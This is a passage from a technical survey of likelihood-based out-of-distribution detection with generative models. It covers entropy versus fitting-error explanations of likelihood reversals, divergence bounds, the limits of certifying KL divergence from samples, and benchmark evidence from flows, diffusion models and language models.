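Kamkari and colleagues also assume that the supports are disjoint, but they reject poor fit as the cause because likelihoods fail to separate foreign images even from the model's own samples. For instance, a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave its own samples notably lower likelihoods than it gave MNIST digits. A model fits the distribution of its own samples perfectly, so foreign images can receive higher likelihoods even when there is no fitting error.

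This observation is compatible with a learning error. In the mixture with ε = 10⁻⁹, the model's own samples also score below draws from R, because of an error relative to P. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, since Kamkari and colleagues accept that the model can differ from the true distribution in a region of tiny volume, and Zhang and colleagues describe the error in the same terms. The evidence from samples does rule out the idea that these flows score foreign images highly only because their samples differ from the training images.

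### Experiments that could separate the explanations

With synthetic data drawn from a known density p, researchers could measure how much entropy and divergence each contribute to the likelihoods. Averaged over samples, −log p estimates the entropy, and log p − log p_θ estimates the divergence, which is the model's error.

Some existing experiments come close to separating the explanations but do not. When Kim and Yoon added noise to SVHN images, the likelihoods under Glow fell, as the entropic explanation predicts. But noise also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, so Kirichenko and colleagues would predict the same result. Zhang and colleagues used Glow as the true distribution, but a flow trained on CIFAR-10 already gives SVHN images high density, so a second flow that reproduced those scores would be correct.

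One way to remove entropy from the comparison is to build two sources, one from 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and the other from 50,000 images of house numbers. Each source picks one of its images at random and adds fresh Gaussian noise, with the same small variance for both. As long as the noise is small compared with the distances between images, both sources have the same entropy, ln 50,000 plus the entropy of the noise. The true densities are averages of 50,000 Gaussian densities, which a computer can evaluate. If a flow trained on the first source still gave the second a higher average log-likelihood, then by the identity for the gap, KL(Q||P_θ) would have to be smaller than KL(P||P_θ). The drawback is that a flow could match the first source only by memorising all 50,000 photographs, so part of its error would come from generalising, which users normally want.

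The PixelCNN++ models could be used for a test without this drawback. One could treat the model trained to give digits low likelihoods as the true distribution and train a new PixelCNN++ on its samples in the ordinary way. The true probability of every digit would then be known and low. A second new model would be trained on samples from an ordinary PixelCNN++, under which digits have high probability. If both new models scored digits above clothing, the first new model's reversal would be a learning error, and a high likelihood for digits would be no evidence of their true density. If only the second did so, the samples would contain enough information to determine the ranking, and the reversals seen with real clothing would be harder to dismiss as learning errors.

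## Can the conditions be checked, and do the bounds say anything at real scale?

Whether the density Glow assigns to house numbers is wrong depends on the true density of photographs, which nobody knows. Many guarantees also depend on unknown quantities. They assume that the model fits well, that the out-of-distribution source is far from the training distribution, or that a network does not distort distances too much. For images of realistic size, some of these assumptions are far too demanding, and no realistic amount of data can confirm others.

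### A small error per coordinate

An error of 0.1 bits per dimension sounds small. On a 32 by 32 colour image it adds up to 0.1 × 3,072 × ln 2, or about 213 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation between P and the model to √(213/2), about 10.3, although total variation can never exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality,

TV(P, P_θ) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P||P_θ))),

always gives a limit below 1, but here the limit falls short of 1 by only 2 × 10⁻⁹³.

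| Model error, nats per image | Bits per dimension | Pinsker limit on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber limit on TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.2 | 0.99998 |
| 36.6 | 0.017 | 4.3 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 213 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹³ |

A sharper inequality would not help much, because the total variation can be that large. Suppose the genuine data are standard Gaussian and the model is the shrunken Gaussian. The model's error is only 36.6 nats, or 0.017 bits per dimension, but a threshold on the distance from the origin separates the two distributions almost perfectly, and their total variation is 0.99996. A model can also have an error of 213 nats and a total variation of only 0.01, if it scores 99% of genuine images correctly and the other 1% about 21,300 nats too low. For errors of this size, the number of bits per dimension does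 not show whether the total variation is large or small.

The latent-space argument of Yufeng Zhang and colleagues subtracts the model's total variation from that between P and Q. If the only available upper bound on the model's total variation is practically 1, the argument guarantees nothing. Guarantees based on measured scores still hold. Conformal calibration limits false alarms however bad the model is, and the entropy argument about uniform noise uses the model's average score on genuine images, which already includes the fitting error.

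Users cannot confirm that a model's error is only 0.1 bits per dimension, because a held-out score estimates KL(P||P_θ) + H(P), and the entropy H(P) is unknown. If a second model scores 0.1 bits per dimension better, the first model's error must be at least 213 nats, but no such comparison gives an upper limit on the error.

Suppose a source picks images at random from a bank of a trillion images drawn from P. A sample of 60,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10, would contain the same bank entry twice with a probability of about 0.2%. If it has no repeats, it looks exactly like a sample from P. But the source's entropy is at most ln 10¹², or 27.6 nats, so a model that scores 3 bits per dimension, or 6,388 nats per image, is at least 6,360 nats from the source. Any upper limit on model error that is valid for every source has to allow for such a bank, so it cannot be much lower than the score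 itself.

### Certifying a divergence from samples

The latent-space argument also assumes that KL(Q||P) is large. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that samples can certify only a small divergence without assumptions about the distributions.

Suppose a procedure takes N samples from P, a complete description of Q and a permitted error rate δ, and returns a number. Suppose also that, for every Q, P and δ, this number is at most KL(Q||P) with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, for N ≥ 2, the number is also at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

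With 50,000 training images, ln N is 10.8. The shrunken Gaussian is 31.8 nats from P, so no valid procedure can reliably certify its divergence with this many images, even when given the formula for Q. Certifying it would take at least e^31.83, or about 67 trillion, genuine samples.

The proof mixes a little of Q into P, as the earlier mixture argument did with the model. Let P̃ draw from P with probability 1 − 1/N and from Q with probability 1/N. Its density is at least q/N everywhere, so KL(Q||P̃) is at most ln N. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4, a sample of size N from P̃ contains no draws from Q and has the same distribution as a sample from P. If B exceeded ln N with probability more than 4δ on samples from P, it would therefore exceed ln N, and hence KL(Q||P̃), with probability more than δ on samples from P̃. This contradicts the assumption that B is valid for every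 distribution.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that if a procedure has only samples from both sources, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the divergence between them.

This limit can nearly be reached. Suppose a detector, fixed in advance, flags all of 50,000 fresh foreign images and none of 50,000 fresh genuine ones. With 95% confidence, its false-alarm rate is below 0.0074% and its power is above 99.99%. Reducing each input to a verdict cannot increase the KL divergence, so KL(Q||P) is at least 9.5 nats. The same test results would give the same lower bound for the shrunken Gaussian, whose actual divergence is 31.8 nats, and for the source of absolute values, whose divergence is 2,129 nats.

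### Assumptions that escape the limit

McAllester and Stratos point out that the limit may not apply to bounds for specific kinds of distribution. An assumption helps if it rules out the mixture P̃.

Assuming a Gaussian form makes it possible to estimate the divergence from few images. If each source is a centred Gaussian with the same variance in every coordinate, 100 images from each supply 307,200 values per source. That is enough to estimate each variance to within about 0.26% and the divergence of the shrunken Gaussian to within about 1 nat.

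Independence of the coordinates under P also helps, because KL(Q||P) is then at least the sum of the divergences in the individual coordinates. For the source of absolute values, each coordinate contributes ln 2, which is far below ln N. With 50,000 genuine images, one could certify at least 2,065 of the 2,129 nats with 95% confidence. This does not apply to photographs, because their pixels are not independent.

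A third way out is to make the concentration assumption from the change-of-measure bound. Under that assumption, a rise of Δ in the average score implies a divergence of at least Δ²/(2v), which is 27.7 nats for the shrunken Gaussian. The mixture P̃ violates the assumption because one draw in N scores about 292 nats too high, far more often than a Gaussian tail allows. But a sample of size N has a good chance of containing no such draw, so the assumption cannot be verified from the data.

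For real images, the certificate is small even if the assumption holds. The earlier estimates for Glow were a rise of 2,290 nats from CIFAR-10 to SVHN and a standard deviation of around 1,300 nats for single CIFAR-10 images. If v equals the variance, the certified divergence from these estimates is only 1.6 nats.

A known upper limit on q/p would help only if it were smaller than N, since q/p̃ never exceeds N. Assuming that P is fixed but unknown does not help with a finite sample either. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) proves that samples cannot in general give accurate estimates of KL divergence (relative entropy) or mutual information. It reconciles this with a published confidence bound for mutual information by noting that the sample size required for that bound depends on the true distribution. A user who does not know the distribution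 cannot tell when the sample is large enough.

### Why detecting a difference is easier

Showing that two sources differ only requires ruling out that they are the same, but certifying a divergence of 31.8 nats requires ruling out every pair of sources closer than that, including mixtures that differ from P only once in many thousands of draws.

Ten draws from the shrunken Gaussian will almost certainly all score higher than any of ten draws from P. If the sources were the same, this would happen once in 184,756 trials. Twenty images are therefore enough to establish that the sources differ, but certifying the size of the difference in nats takes trillions of images.

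Mutual information gives another way to certify a difference. It measures, in nats, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *A Finite-Sample, Distribution-Free, Probabilistic Lower Bound on Mutual Information* (VanderKraats and Banerjee) gives a lower bound for a channel with a binary input and a one-dimensional output. In a detection experiment, the input would be the source of an image and the output its log-likelihood. Because the input is binary, the mutual information cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the limit of ln N is not a problem here.

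A measured AUROC also gives a lower bound on the total variation between the two sources. If the total variation is t, the power at a false-alarm rate α is at most α + t, so the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2. Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.105 for the likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones gives 0.895, so the total variation is at least about 0.54. This calculation requires images from the foreign source but no assumption about the model.

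### Lipschitz constants and support gaps

Theorems that use a Lipschitz constant need an upper bound on it, but samples give only a lower bound, because an untested pair of inputs may have a larger ratio of output change to input change. In the Gaussian example, the steepest gradient of the log-density among a million draws is about 59. Multiplying this by the Wasserstein distance of 5.54 would suggest that the average score changes by at most 326 nats. The true change of 291.8 nats is close to this figure, but 59 is not a Lipschitz constant because the gradient has no upper limit.

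One can get an upper limit on how much a neural network stretches distances by multiplying the upper limits for its layers. The result is valid, but the slack multiplies too. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2 give a limit of 1,024, even if each layer shrinks the direction that the previous one stretches most.

The guarantee by Huang and colleagues for variational autoencoders also involves the constants K and k, which describe how well the encoder keeps distant images apart. They prove that, up to a factor of 2 in K, their condition is the same as requiring

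d(x, y) ≤ K · (distance between the codes of x and y) + k

for every pair of images. One could therefore estimate K by searching for the smallest change in the code that a given change in the image can produce. They suggest borrowing techniques that certify a network's robustness to adversarial changes.

Even their example of a large code, with 1,000 means and 1,000 standard deviations, has fewer than the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1. A form of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which concerns continuous maps into spaces of lower dimension, then implies that any continuous encoder with 2,000 outputs gives some image the same code as its photographic negative, and that at least 1,072 of that image's values are 0 or 1. The two images are at least √1,072, or 32.7, apart, so k must be at least 32.7. The theorem's lower limit on the distance between codes,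 (m − k)/K, is therefore positive only if the margin m between the sources exceeds 32.7, and no two images can be more than 55.4 apart. The proof needs the condition only for images that P and Q produce, which might allow a smaller k, but Q is unknown.

Support gaps, like Lipschitz constants, are hard to check from samples. The smallest distance between a genuine and a foreign image in two samples is only an upper limit on the gap, and further images can only lower that limit. The learner that Garov and Chaudhuri analyse needs a lower limit τ in advance. It may accept foreign inputs if τ is too large, and it needs an enormous number of samples if τ is too small. Anyone with enough foreign images to study the gap could also measure the detector's power against that source directly, so the theorem is mainly useful for sources that nobody has sampled, where the gap is hardest to estimate.

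Published studies have only partly evaluated these quantities on real data. Huang and colleagues measured the reconstruction errors in their theorem but none of its other quantities. The false-alarm limit of Bomatter and colleagues contains no unknown constants, but at δ = 0.05 bringing it within one percentage point of the target would require about 1.06 million calibration images.

### Evidence from diffusion models and language models

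The likelihood reversal persists in better generative models. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues tested a continuous flow, a close relative of a diffusion model. They trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for 500,000 steps by flow matching, in which a network learns the direction of travel along straight lines between noise and images. They then compared ordinary test images with corrupted versions. The table gives AUROCs for six of the 19 corruptions, pooled over all severity levels.

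| Corruption | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The flow is the same in every row, and so is its fit error, but the AUROC of the likelihood ranges from 0.19 to 1.00. A guarantee that depends only on how well the model fits genuine data therefore could not predict which corruptions the model will detect. The entropy identity fits the pattern better, since adding noise raises entropy and blurring tends to lower it, but it does not give exact AUROC values.

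Bomatter and colleagues also trained five flows from different starting points and penalised images on which their likelihoods disagreed. This score, called WAIC, had an AUROC of only 0.332 on SVHN house numbers. The flows disagreed about as much on these as on CIFAR-10 images. If the high likelihoods are errors, all five flows share them, which fits the view that architecture and training cause them.

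In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the Diffusion Transformer's loss failed to detect textures. Even the entropy identity holds only approximately for this model, because its loss is not the likelihood itself.

The usual score for language models is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The identity for average scores applies to the log-likelihood of text as well as images, so repetitive foreign text can score well because its entropy is low. Perplexity also depends on how the model splits the text into tokens. If two models give the same text a log-likelihood of −2,000 nats, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2.

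The numerical limits are no better for text. An error of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, which puts the Bretagnolle–Huber limit within 10⁻²² of 1. With a billion training texts, ln N is 20.7 nats, so the largest divergence one could certify without further assumptions is about 0.02 nats per token. Conformal calibration still limits false alarms if new genuine texts are exchangeable with the calibration texts. The latent-space theorem does not apply to perplexity, because an autoregressive language model has no invertible map to a Gaussian.

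For their language experiment, Li and colleagues used BART, a language model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on Multi-NLI, the dataset used for training. They used its uncertainty about the label, rather than perplexity, to detect two other sets of sentence pairs, SNLI and QNLI. With a threshold that accepted 95% of genuine inputs, the detectors missed more than 95% of SNLI and more than 92% of QNLI, about as many as random flagging would miss. SNLI poses the same task as Multi-NLI, so the classifier may be right to be confident there. The result is evidence against classifier uncertainty as a detector, but it leaves open how well perplexity would have done.

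### What a benchmark can establish

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared detectors based on image classifiers on 16 pairs of genuine and foreign datasets, using the same architecture and training procedure throughout. No method was best on every pair. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN, a score based on the classifier's adjusted class probabilities, on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only 3 when they trained on 10% of the genuine data. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from few images.

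They also built two small two-dimensional datasets to show that such reversals do not depend on implementation details. In the first, the foreign points lie far from both the genuine data and the boundary between the classes. A detector that uses distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1, while one that uses the classifier's confidence has an AUROC of 0. In the second, the foreign points lie near the boundary and close to a few genuine outliers. The confidence detector then has an AUROC of 1 and the distance detector only 0.325. The classifiers label all genuine test points correctly in both datasets, so their accuracy does not indicate which detector will fail.

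Generative detectors show the same inconsistency. In the table of corruptions, SITN is the best of the four on JPEG compression and the worst on Gaussian noise. Serrà and colleagues used the input-complexity correction to fix the reversal on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. When Bomatter and colleagues applied it to a flow trained on CelebA, the AUROC fell from 0.728 to 0.224 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 on SVHN. They used PNG as the compressor, and another might have done better.

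The way images are resized can decide a comparison. CelebA photographs are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so an experimenter has to resize one set to match the other. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier diffusion-based method whose AUROC was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which blurred them, and 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA photographs instead. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) also warn that resizing alters the fine detail their detector uses to find changes in lighting or camera quality.

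A benchmark shows how well a detector works on the sources it contains. With 10,000 genuine and 26,032 foreign test images, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.105 is 0.100 to 0.110. Generalizing to other sources is much harder. Even if the 16 pairs were drawn independently from all the pairs users will meet, winning 12 of them would be compatible with a true win rate of 48% to 93%. A method that won all 16 might still lose on 17% of new pairs. But researchers choose the pairs for convenience, and these 16 share only three training sets.

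### Measurements that would test a guarantee

Lily Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow as the true distribution, so they knew both p and p_θ. This setup allows the total variation between the two to be measured directly, because it is the average under P of max(0, 1 − p_θ(x)/p(x)). Each term in the average lies between 0 and 1, so 40,000 fresh draws from P would give the total variation to within 0.007 with 95% confidence. Repeating this for models of different quality would show how closely a model must fit before the latent-space inequality guarantees anything.

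The margin in the theorem for variational autoencoders can also be measured for a given foreign source. One could set aside some genuine images as references and choose a radius r. Any image within r of a reference is at least m away from any image that lies farther than r + m from every reference. The share of fresh genuine images within r of a reference and the share of fresh foreign images farther than r + m from every reference then give valid estimates of how much of P and Q is separated by m. This method can miss a real separation, as it would for the source of absolute values, whose distances to the references look just like those of genuine data.

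A guarantee of power can be tested when it covers a finite class of sources. The corrupted CIFAR-10 images have 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 95 sources with 10,000 test images each. Suppose someone claims that a detector with a fixed threshold catches at least 90% of the images from every source. If it flags at least 91% of the test images from each one, the claim holds for all 95 at once with 95% confidence, after correcting for the number of tests. The claim would not cover severities between the five levels. Including them would require a limit on how quickly power changes with severity, and testing more levels would at least show whether a proposed limit is too low.
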